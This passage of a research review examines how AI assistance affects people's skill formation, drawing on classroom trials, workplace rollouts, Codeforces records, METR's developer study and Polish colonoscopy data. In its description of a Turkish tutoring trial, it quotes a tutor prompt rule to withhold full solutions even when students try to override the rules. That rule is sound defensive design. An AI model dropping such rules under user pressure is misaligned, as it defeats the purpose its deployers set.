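The figures for Maier and Wu were calculated from the averages and test statistics in their papers. With only 52 developers, the true effect in the last row could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −1.3, so it's too early to say that AI harms new skills more than old ones. Greater harm to new skills would make sense, though, because missing a few minutes of practice doesn't make a person forget fractions, but someone who lets AI write their first Trio program may never have learned how Trio works.

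In other experiments, people who had used AI did better afterwards than people who had not. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, some with AI and some without. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them, though these students, too, had chosen how to use it. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing with AI improved more by the next day than people who practised without it, despite making less effort.

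The kind of task probably explains part of the disagreement. Lira and colleagues suggest that AI may teach by example. A finished cover letter shows a reader what a good one looks like, while the answer to a fraction problem teaches much less. A chatbot can also give information to a student new to a topic, whereas the developers learning Trio already had written explanations of what they needed to know.

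The other popular explanation is how people use the AI. Fan (2026) reviews this literature in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* and finds experiments that randomly assigned access to AI or the kind of assistant, but none that randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did themselves. Nearly all the results fit the idea that learning depends on who does the thinking, but it remains unproven because in every case motivated or able people may have been more willing to do the thinking themselves.

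### Minutes of use and years of use

The fraction solvers, puzzle solvers and developers had AI for about 10 to 35 minutes and were all tested straight afterwards. Their losses cannot be multiplied to estimate the effect over a working life. If each session took another 6 points off a person's score at fractions, someone who started at 77% would score zero after 13 sessions. The loss might vanish overnight and return with each session, or it might grow slowly as people get less and less practice, and a test on the first day could not distinguish between the two.

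*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) studied people learning to spot misinformation over four weeks. Each session tested them before, during and after they used AI. Their accuracy just after using AI fell by 7.7 percentage points at each step over the four weeks, while their accuracy at the start of a session fell by 3.5. They seem to have partly recovered between sessions. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out, the study had no comparison group that went without AI for the four weeks, so boredom or harder items could also have caused the decline.

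Delayed tests have found both positive and negative effects. The gains in writing and in knowledge of a new topic were still present in tests a day and a week later. But Fan also describes a trial in which people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later.

There is even less evidence on gradual access. Most participants went from no AI to full access and back to none within an hour. The two prices in the puzzle experiment come closest to degrees of access, but each person's price stayed the same throughout. The four developers who began by asking the AI questions and ended by having it write everything increased their use in steps, and they learned very little about the second task. However, they chose to increase their use, and the increase happened within about 20 minutes.

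*Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026) presents a theoretical model of two people who receive the same total amount of AI help, one at the start of training and the other only after a period of working alone. In the model, early help usually does more harm, because the person settles into one way of working before trying others. Late help can do more harm if such habits fade quickly, because it is more recent. The only trial of timing among these studies, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), randomly gave some students on a mathematical proofs course earlier access to AI, which raised their homework marks but made no significant difference to their marks on an exam without AI.

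An experiment that tested gradual deployment directly would give two groups the same total amount of AI help over several weeks. One group would start with hints and move on to full answers, while the other would get the same mix of hints and full answers from the first day. Both groups would take a test a month after losing access.

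## Classroom and course trials of different kinds of AI help

In most laboratory experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI for answers or for hints, so researchers can't tell whether that choice affected their learning. School trials can avoid this problem by giving different classes different tools. Courses also last long enough for researchers to test students weeks later.

### A chatbot and a guided tutor

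*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in about fifty mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam whose problems closely resembled the practice problems. All students could use textbooks and notes while practising. Classes were randomly assigned to have no other help, a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or a guided tutor based on the same model.

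The chatbot and the tutor looked the same on screen and differed only in their hidden instructions. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes both sets. The chatbot's instructions contained the current problem, asked GPT-4 to help the student through it, and told it to follow the student's instructions carefully. The tutor's instructions had stricter rules:

- Ask what the student has done so far and where they are stuck, and give no help until they have answered.
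- Explain any mistake, then give a hint, starting with as little information as possible. If necessary, the hint can include the next step.
- Tell the student whether their answer is correct. If they got it without guidance, ask them to explain it.
- Never give the full solution, even if the student tries to override the rules.

Teachers also supplied the solution to each problem, a list of likely mistakes, and advice on responding to them. One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The tutor's instructions gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and suggested starting with a question about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student thought the slope was 2, the tutor had to point out that the equation was not yet in the form y = mx + c.

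These are the average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' previous grades:

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI. That percentage looks large partly because the exam was hard and all scores were low. The loss was 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations, similar to the loss in the larger of the two American fraction experiments.

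Students with the tutor more than doubled their practice scores, but on the exam they did about as well as students who had a textbook and no AI. The margin of error ran from roughly 3 points worse to 2 points better. The tutor therefore avoided the chatbot's harm but produced no detectable gain in skill on the exam.

The school could not have learned this from practice scores or by asking the students. Students with the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it, and students with the chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. The drop in scores from practice to exam would also have misled the school, because the drop was largest in the tutor group, at 33 points.

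### Wrong answers or missing practice

Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor both withheld solutions and had the correct ones to work from. When Bastani and colleagues asked the chatbot for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Students who used it might therefore have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods.

To check this, Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which the chatbot often made mistakes with problems on which it rarely did. Its errors of logic clearly lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors, which students should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as its errors of logic did. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" The researchers conclude that most students were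 copying the chatbot's answers.

This is probably right, though the evidence doesn't rule out the other explanation. They estimate that a chatbot that never made a mistake would still have caused about two-thirds of the exam loss, but the margin of error includes no loss at all. Today's models would get nearly all of these problems right, which removes the danger of learning wrong methods but also makes copying more rewarding.

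### A surprise test after 45 days

The Turkish exams came straight after practice, but *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) tested students after 45 days. Barcaui gave 120 Brazilian business students two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI, and randomly chose who could use ChatGPT. Among the 85 students who later took a surprise multiple-choice test, those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5% and those who had not scored 68.5%. This trial is the source of the 11-point loss in Fan's review.

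The ChatGPT group also spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusts for study time, the gap shrinks to 6.5 points. This adjustment is rough, because conscientious students may both study longer and remember more. But it suggests that a good part of the loss came from stopping early, which students could avoid by using the time they save to test themselves.

Nobody tested the students just after their talks, so the trial cannot establish Barcaui's claim that people who study with AI forget faster. The paper's forgetting curves start both groups at an assumed 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less to begin with and then forgotten at the normal rate.

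The trial has other weaknesses. Each student presented one topic, but the test covered all of them, and almost 30% of the students never took the test. Nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI, although if some of them used it, the true loss is probably larger. The trial is reasonable evidence that unguided use of ChatGPT can reduce learning, but the 11-point figure is not very reliable.

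### Trials in which AI raised scores

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the wider evidence in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026). Of the 1,686 papers on AI in education they had collected by the end of June, 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect. They conclude that students are more likely to learn when AI explains things or guides practice than when it does their work for them, but neither use helps consistently.

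Four of the larger trials of AI help for students show how mixed the results are:

| Setting | Students | What one group had | What the other group had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in Sierra Leone, eight weeks | 1,423 | AI-guided work in half the lessons | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 standard deviations |
| Python course in Taiwan, five months | 770 | AI tutor, with problems chosen for each student | Same tutor, with problems in a fixed order | +0.15 standard deviations on an exam without AI |
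| Mathematics in 20 American schools | 6,997 | Practice software with an AI tutor | Same software without the tutor | No overall gain on a later test |
| Online economics course in Turkey, one semester | 28,833 | Personal AI-written study messages | Ordinary course materials | Slightly better midterm scores, no effect on final exam scores |

The gain in Sierra Leone is substantial, but it can't be credited to the AI alone, because teachers set the goals, students worked in pairs with Google's Gemini, and the class discussed the results. Google was also one of the organisations behind the trial. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more, so the programme may have widened the gap between them and their classmates.

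The Taiwanese trial in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and Kung, 2026) gives more evidence about what kind of help works. All the students had the same chatbot. For one group, an algorithm used students' conversations and behaviour to choose their next problem, while the other group worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The algorithm did none of the students' work for them, and beginners gained the most from it. Chung and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to greater engagement. Because both groups had the chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether the chatbot itself helped.

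In the American trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, the AI tutor slowed students down, so they answered fewer questions. It helped on only one practised item, and only when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. That rule may have mattered because it made them show they could do the work.

General chatbots can also help. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked 179 students, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group did better on average in the final exam. Students who were good at questioning ChatGPT and checking its answers gained a lot, while the others gained little or did worse. Everyone could bring a page of notes to the exam, so the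 scores partly reflect the quality of their notes.

This agrees with Contractor and Reyes's finding that AI helped students learn an unfamiliar topic. It seems to conflict with the Turkish trial, but the students had different incentives. Anand and Idan's students had no assignment to hand in, so asking ChatGPT to do their work would have gained them nothing. In Turkey, practice scores counted towards final grades, which rewarded students for copying. If this explains the difference, a school could reduce the harm by not grading practice, whichever AI tool it uses. No trial has tested this directly.

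### Whether hints beat answers

The evidence is mixed on whether AI should give students hints and withhold answers. The success of the guided tutor suggests that it should, but other trials give the idea less support. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which GPT-5 gave feedback to 199 American college students. Students who immediately saw the correct answer and an explanation scored higher afterwards than students who first had to work through encouragement and hints. In German schools, Fütterer and colleagues added learning-strategy prompts to a chatbot and found no improvement over the ordinary version.

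One possible explanation is that students learn more from an answer if they have tried the problem first, because they can compare their own reasoning with it. The logic-puzzle experiment gave slight evidence of this benefit. However, Singh and colleagues required some data science students to write their own debugging hints before seeing the AI's, and this made no significant difference to their later test scores.

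The guided tutor's advantage may also have come from its notes on likely mistakes, which were written by teachers who knew the class. Walker and colleagues point out that the less successful tools in the other trials had no such notes.

*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) relates students' conversations with a general-purpose assistant to their scores on three exams taken without AI. How much the assistant guided students rather than solving problems for them explained only another 1 to 2 percentage points of the variation in scores, and the effect was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against guidance, because the assistant gave substantial help most of the time and students were not randomly assigned different amounts of it.

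### Withdrawing help as the learner improves

A good human tutor changes how much help they give. Education researchers call temporary support *scaffolding* and its gradual removal *fading*. According to *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026), a design for workplace training software, the learning scientist Roy Pea considers fading central to scaffolding. If the support never goes away, a good performance may show only what the person and the tool can do together.

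A teacher who fades support gives less help as the learner progresses. An employer who introduces AI in steps usually gives people more help each time, on a schedule that normally depends on when the product is ready.

The traditional rule is to increase help after a failure and reduce it after a success. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built an AI programming tutor that applies this rule to each decision in a task. Suppose a learner is writing a program that calculates prices and has to decide whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. The tutor responds in stages:

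1. It asks about the decision and says where to look for the answer.
2. If the learner doesn't make use of this, it asks again with a specific hint.
3. If the learner is still stuck, it shows a contrasting case.
4. After a fixed number of attempts, it makes that one decision for the learner and moves on.

As soon as the learner makes progress, the tutor returns to the first stage.

Hou and colleagues had 131 adults use this tutor, an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that only asked questions, each on a different Python task. The adaptive tutor required as much thinking as the question-only tutor but frustrated learners less. It gave away the full answer in one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor. The study measured how people worked with the tutors and how they felt, so it doesn't show whether anyone programmed better afterwards without help. The fading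 also happened within single tasks and restarted with each decision, whereas an apprentice would need help to fade over months.

Rotter and colleagues ran the closest trial with a learning outcome, and Walker and colleagues summarise its results. An algorithm controlled whether and when 105 university students in Spain could use a chatbot during three reading tasks. These students scored higher on a later test than students with unrestricted access, but not significantly higher than students with no chatbot. As with the guided tutor in Turkey, better control of the help avoided a loss of skill but did not clearly improve it.

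The tables in the Stanford review describe no student trial that gradually withdrew AI help over a whole course as students improved. Gradually withdrawing help, known as fading, is a well-established teaching principle, but its benefits with current AI are mostly untested.

Fading, or gradually withdrawing AI help, is hard to do well. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) points out that AI keeps adapting its help to learners, which makes it difficult to judge when they could manage without it. Students can also avoid the restrictions. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI tutor's limits when they had the option, and any student can open another chatbot in a new window. Fading therefore works best when learners want the skill themselves or know they will face a test without AI.

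### What years of practice records can show

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Some of them reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) or the school-level International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants work under supervision and without AI. The study is observational, so it did not assign anyone to use AI, and Codeforces does not record who used it.

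Yao distinguishes a *substitute* mode, in which AI does the practice for the learner, from a *complement* mode, in which the learner still makes the effort and AI explains or checks. In Yao's model, unaided skill is

z = L(e, a), with L(0, a) = 0

where e is the learner's effort and a is their use of AI. Effort builds skill, and AI makes that effort more productive, but AI without effort builds none. Two people with the same a can therefore produce equally good work with AI and have very different skill. These are assumptions of the model, not findings.

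The records don't show AI use, so Yao looks for indirect signs of it. Someone who submits AI-written code should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per solved problem, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combines these three measures into one score.

Among Codeforces users who had not reached either final, those with more AI-like practice improved less. Users who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of 300. The link was close to zero for people who had started competing before 2019 and strongest for those who had started after June 2021, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out. There was no significant link among finalists.

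The relationship seemed to reverse at the ICPC finals. Among finalists who had started after Copilot's release, those whose practice had become more AI-like were on teams that solved slightly more problems. Each standard deviation of shift towards AI-like practice was associated with about 0.12 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also prohibit AI, had already eliminated people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who used AI to help them practise.

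This would fit the classroom results, but the evidence for it is thin. The ICPC result comes from only 67 people and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). It also concerns changes in practice, while the Codeforces result concerns the level of practice. When Yao looks at changes in practice on Codeforces, the link with smaller gains disappears.

The practice score may not measure AI use very well either. Programmers who started between 2019 and mid-2021 practised in much the same way, at the same stage of their careers, as those who started after Copilot's release. There was no jump when ChatGPT appeared, and the shift was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct first attempt. Yao reports all this and does not attribute the shift to AI alone.

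A supervised test can distinguish an excellent programmer from someone who pasted in the answers, even if their practice records look alike. But it mainly measures skill that people already have, and Yao's data can't show whether expecting a test also makes them practise properly.

### Effects beyond one term

Very little is known about whether AI's effects on learning last longer than a term. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether gains persist. Contractor and Reyes found a gain after a week. The Taiwanese course lasted five months, but its exam came at the end. In the Turkish economics course, the benefit had disappeared by the final exam.

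One of the longest randomised trials in the review lasted a school year and involved about 19,000 students in Brazil. Ferman and colleagues published it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. AI feedback on students' writing improved their essay scores, and adding human graders brought no further improvement. This result is encouraging for tools that comment on students' own work, but it provides little evidence about chatbots that can write the whole essay.

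The most worrying longer-term evidence comes from ordinary use. Rismanchian and colleagues examined 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an American mathematics learning platform, from before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared plain-text problems, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with harder-to-paste problems based on graphs. After the release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests of what students remembered, the odds of a correct answer to a text problem fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. For a student who would otherwise have had an 80% chance of answering correctly, that is a drop to 75%.

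Comparing the two kinds of problem rules out many other explanations, such as a general decline in mathematics after the pandemic, which should have affected both. But the platform did not record who used a chatbot, so the figure is an average across all students, from those who copied every answer to those who copied none.

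## Staggered rollouts in workplaces

Employers rarely test workers without AI, as schools routinely do with students, so most research on AI at work measures assisted performance. But companies often give a tool to some employees before others, which provides researchers with a comparison group they could seldom get on request.

### How the method works

Suppose a company gives team A an AI assistant in March and team B the same assistant in June. These are the customer requests that each person handles per day:

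| Team | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (assistant from March) | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| B (assistant from June) | 18 | 20 | +2 |

Team B improved by 2 without the assistant, perhaps because customers were asking easier questions that spring. The estimated effect of the assistant is therefore 6 − 2 = 4 requests a day. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It compares changes, so the teams can start at different levels.

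The estimate is right only if both teams would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. If the company started with team A because half its members were off sick in February, A would have recovered anyway, and the estimate would wrongly count that recovery as an effect of the assistant. There must also be no spillover between the teams. If people in A pass on good answers to people in B, B improves too and the effect looks too small. Finally, B must not change its behaviour because it expects the assistant in June. If its members stop studying the product manual, they fall behind and the effect looks too large.

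Team B may also get a better assistant, because the developer has had three more months to work on it. An average over both teams then mixes two versions of the tool. A subtler problem arises if analysts use Team A as the comparison group when Team B starts in June. Suppose B improves by 4 that summer, while A improves by 3 because its members are still getting better at using the assistant. Subtracting A's gain from B's gives an effect of only 1. Economists call comparisons like this "forbidden comparisons", and newer methods avoid them by comparing each team only with people who don't have the tool yet.

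Even a perfect staggered rollout has two limits for studying skill. Once team B has the assistant, no team without it is left to compare with team A, so the clean comparison lasts only three months. Team A also had the assistant's help with its 26 requests, so that count doesn't measure the team's skill.

### A chat assistant in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, covers 5,172 agents, most of them from the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on a GPT model, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, before ChatGPT existed. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could edit or ignore its output.

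Agents needed a three-hour training session to get access, and only two people ran the sessions. Managers also tried to send members of the same team to different sessions, so that someone was always there to answer customers. As a result, colleagues in the same team started on different dates. To allow for these different start dates, the researchers used the equation

y = α + δ + β·AI + γ·X + noise

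where y is an agent's performance in a given month, α is that agent's usual level, and δ is anything that affected everyone that month, such as tax season. X is how long the agent had been in the job. AI is 1 once the agent has access and 0 before, so β is the effect of access.

Access to the AI assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Agents in their first month gained the most, and those with over a year in the job gained nothing. Agents who had the assistant did as well after two months in the job as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

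This pattern fits how the AI company trained the system. The training data were past conversations labelled with their outcomes and with whether a top performer had handled them, so the assistant could show a beginner roughly what a top performer would have written. The best agents mostly received suggestions based on their own methods, and they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. They still followed more of the suggestions over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that this could harm later versions of the system, since it learns from these agents' original answers. That would be a small real-world example of people no longer adding to the knowledge that others draw on.

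The comparison is fairly solid, although managers chose who went first and picked agents who were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for those who never got access. The estimated gain was larger when the researchers used the date an agent's team first got the assistant, which managers had less reason to base on one person's performance. Agents who started using the assistant later, and so began with a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier.

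However, AI can narrow the performance gap between beginners and experts without narrowing the gap in their skill. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Gálvez and Lombardi (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, some with AI and some without, and then a task without AI. AI narrowed the gap between people with more and less education on the first task, but their education still affected how well they did unaided.

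### When the assistant stopped working

The call centre's assistant sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for instance, an engineer crashed it while running a test, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose to almost 100%, from the usual 30–40%. Each failure was a short, unplanned test of how agents who had been using the assistant worked without it.

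Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the length of agents' chats during major outages of the assistant with their length before the agents had it. They used length because they had no record of whether each chat had solved the problem. Chats were about 10% to 15% shorter than before while the assistant was working, and about 15% to 25% shorter during outages.

Agents seem to have learned from the assistant, because they worked faster during outages than they had before they got it. If they had only been relying on it, they should have returned to their old speed or become slower. The benefit grew with exposure. Agents who lost the assistant after one month were hardly faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during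 outages, even after months of access.

This finding is almost the reverse of the laboratory results, in which people who asked the AI for answers did worst afterwards. One reason may be that a fraction problem ends when the answer appears, whereas an agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts. The researchers think that agents who never tried the suggestions didn't find out that customers liked those replies. But agents chose how closely to follow the assistant, and those who followed it closely may already have been keener to learn.

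The size of the effect is hard to believe, because the estimates imply that agents worked faster without the assistant than with it. The researchers call these estimates noisy and point out that outages were rare and not necessarily random, so the chats during an outage may have been unusual. The result for agents with three months' exposure could depend heavily on one or two outages. A chat may also be short because the agent gave up on the problem.

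The outages are still decent evidence that a few months with this assistant did not make agents much slower on their own. The result may not apply to current tools, though. This assistant offered no suggestions in about a third of chats, so agents kept practising without it every day. A model from late 2026 would offer suggestions in far more chats.

### A newer trial at Alibaba

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger and cleaner experiment with a more recent assistant. In January 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba randomly gave the assistant to about half of 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks, it diagnosed customers' problems and suggested solutions.

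Agents with access identified the problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall. Customers gave them slightly higher ratings, yet were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem. The weaker agents gained most, as in the American company. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how these agents juggled several chats at once, since those who used it stayed away from each customer for longer. This is more plausible than lost skill, which would be unlikely to show up within four weeks.

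Over the four weeks, agents sent a growing share of suggestions unedited, while the share they edited before sending stayed about the same. They may have learned which suggestions were good, or they may have stopped checking. The trial can't show which, because Alibaba never took the assistant away. The day after the trial ended, the company gave it to everyone.

Another experiment at Alibaba went further and let AI handle some chats itself while people supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) warns that workers who only supervise may lose skill over time. Having them also handle the cases the AI can't take would keep them in practice, but in this experiment, customers who were already upset gave lower ratings when these workers stepped in too late.

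### AI that helps the trainer

In a rollout at a large European financial company, the workers never used the AI themselves, which avoids the main difficulty of measuring skill. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied 147 agents in five teams who answered customers' calls, mostly about pensions. Each team's trainer met every agent for 30 to 60 minutes about every two weeks. Trainers used to prepare by listening to three of the agent's calls. The new system analysed all of the agent's calls and showed the trainer where the agent struggled, for example with calls about unemployment.

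Trainers for two teams got the system in May 2023, followed by those for two more teams in July and the last team in November. The agents still took every call on their own, so call length measured their unassisted performance.

Calls became about 60 seconds, or 9%, shorter, close to the 8.5% reduction in chat length with the American assistant, which helped agents directly. Agents with less than about four months in the job improved by 17% and the others by 7%. The newer agents put customers on hold for less time and improved most on the topics they had found hardest. More experienced agents used fewer filler words. Customer satisfaction rose slightly, though only about 7% of calls received a rating.

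The study also shows how much the choice of comparison group can affect the estimate. Many people in the last team were veterans who were exempt from the standard training and had little left to learn. New agents improve quickly with or without AI, so comparing them with veterans exaggerates the effect. Fouarge and colleagues' estimate fell from 92 seconds to 60 when they adjusted for time in the job. The result barely changed when they checked for spillovers by comparing the two May teams only with the July teams, who worked in a distant office and didn't have the system yet.

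The study's margins of error are probably too narrow, because they assume that the company assigned agents one by one, when it assigned whole teams, and there were only five teams. If one trainer had a good summer, that would look like an effect of the AI. Agents may also have hurried more once they knew their trainer could see every call. Even so, this is encouraging evidence that AI can build skill when it improves the feedback people get and leaves the work to them.

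### Six months of Copilot

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. The firms agreed to keep these assignments for six months.

Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from an average of nearly 12. Those who used it in at least half of the weeks cut their email time by 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many conversations as before. Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The typical participant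 had only one close colleague with Copilot.

These results are about habits, since Dillon and colleagues could see how long people spent on an email but not what was in it. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, notes that the trial did not assess the quality of the work or compare workers of different skill levels. A person who saves three and a half hours a week on email might be getting less practice at explaining things in writing, or just skimming fewer newsletters.

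The trial shows that adoption can vary widely even when a tool has a common release date. In the firm that used Copilot least, the average worker with access opened it in 6% of weeks, compared with 75% in the firm that used it most. Overall use peaked at 55% of workers when they first got access, then settled at about 37%.

### A trial that asks about learning

A study by Bloom and Moore should provide more evidence about skill. According to its entry in a registry of economic experiments, *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026), a large technology company randomly gave some of its sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including an assistant that listens to calls and suggests what to say. The trial involved thousands of employees and ran for several quarters in 2024 and 2025. Each customer deals only with staff who have the tools or only with staff who don't, so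 customers can't carry the effects of AI between the two groups.

Bloom and Moore want to know whether any gains come from learning or from selection. If the weakest salespeople quit after the tools arrive, average performance rises even though nobody has improved. They therefore list both departures and "subsequent learning" as outcomes.

The entry lists the study as ongoing until the end of December 2026 and contains no results. It also does not specify how the researchers will measure learning, and a higher sales rate with the tools still switched on would not be enough to show it. The results will be weaker evidence because the researchers registered the study in May 2026, after the company had run the experiment and done some of its own analysis, and because they see only summary figures produced by the company's staff.

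### Why comparison groups are disappearing

The technology company and Alibaba both gave their tools to everyone when their experiments ended. The European financial company gave its system to the last team in November 2023. These decisions made sense for the business, but they made it impossible to compare people after two or three years of use with similar people who had none. Companies also can no longer keep AI away from the comparison group completely. In the Copilot trial, some workers assigned to go without it got a licence anyway, and anyone could open ChatGPT.

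Some software developers have begun to refuse to work without AI. METR found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower in early 2025. To update this result, METR (2026) started a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use.

Many developers no longer wanted to risk having to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A third compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

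When developers withhold the tasks that AI would speed up most, an experiment underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer withholds the last two tasks, the measured saving is only 10%. METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had been in its first study and by 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, but considers its data very weak evidence of how large.

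The refusals are also evidence of dependence, since they show that giving up AI had become a burden for these people, but they are much weaker evidence of lost skill. People can refuse to work without a tool and still know how. The typical participant had ten years' experience, and the developer who avoided the 20-hour tasks evidently expected to be able to finish them. The pay cut also played a part, as METR had lowered the rate from $150 an hour to $50.

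A withdrawal test would have the same problem, because it will miss the largest losses of skill if the people who rely most on AI won't take part. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It has also considered having each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them would probably decline to join.

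Outages avoid this difficulty because nobody can opt out of them. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, includes a test on 8,997 accounts linked to automated cryptocurrency trading. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading code fell to about 67% of its usual level. It stayed low for two more days, then rose to 123% on the third day after the outage. Over the four days, total releases were about 15% below normal. Trading programs that were already running continued as usual.

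The rebound suggests that many programmers waited for the AI to come back. Waiting out an eight-hour outage is sensible even for someone who could write the code by hand, so the figures can't show how many of them were still able to do that.

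## Doctors, pilots, drivers and game players before and after long use of automation

During a trial, four colonoscopy centres in Poland had AI available on some days and not on others. Their records are now the best-known evidence that AI makes professionals worse at their jobs, though they leave a lot of room for other explanations.

### The Polish colonoscopies

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have a higher rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

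*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. At the end of 2021, their centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. In the three months before installation, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations done on days when the software was off (22.4%). The confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the fall was due to the doctors getting worse, they missed an adenoma they would have found a few months earlier in about one in 17 of the patients examined without the software.

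Whether doctors had AI on a given day depended on the date, so they could not save the software for difficult patients. But the study was not an experiment on skill, because all 19 doctors got the software and were compared only with themselves at an earlier date. Anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered detection.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. That is possible, but neither figure includes the screening examinations that stopped, so the doctors'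 total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did.

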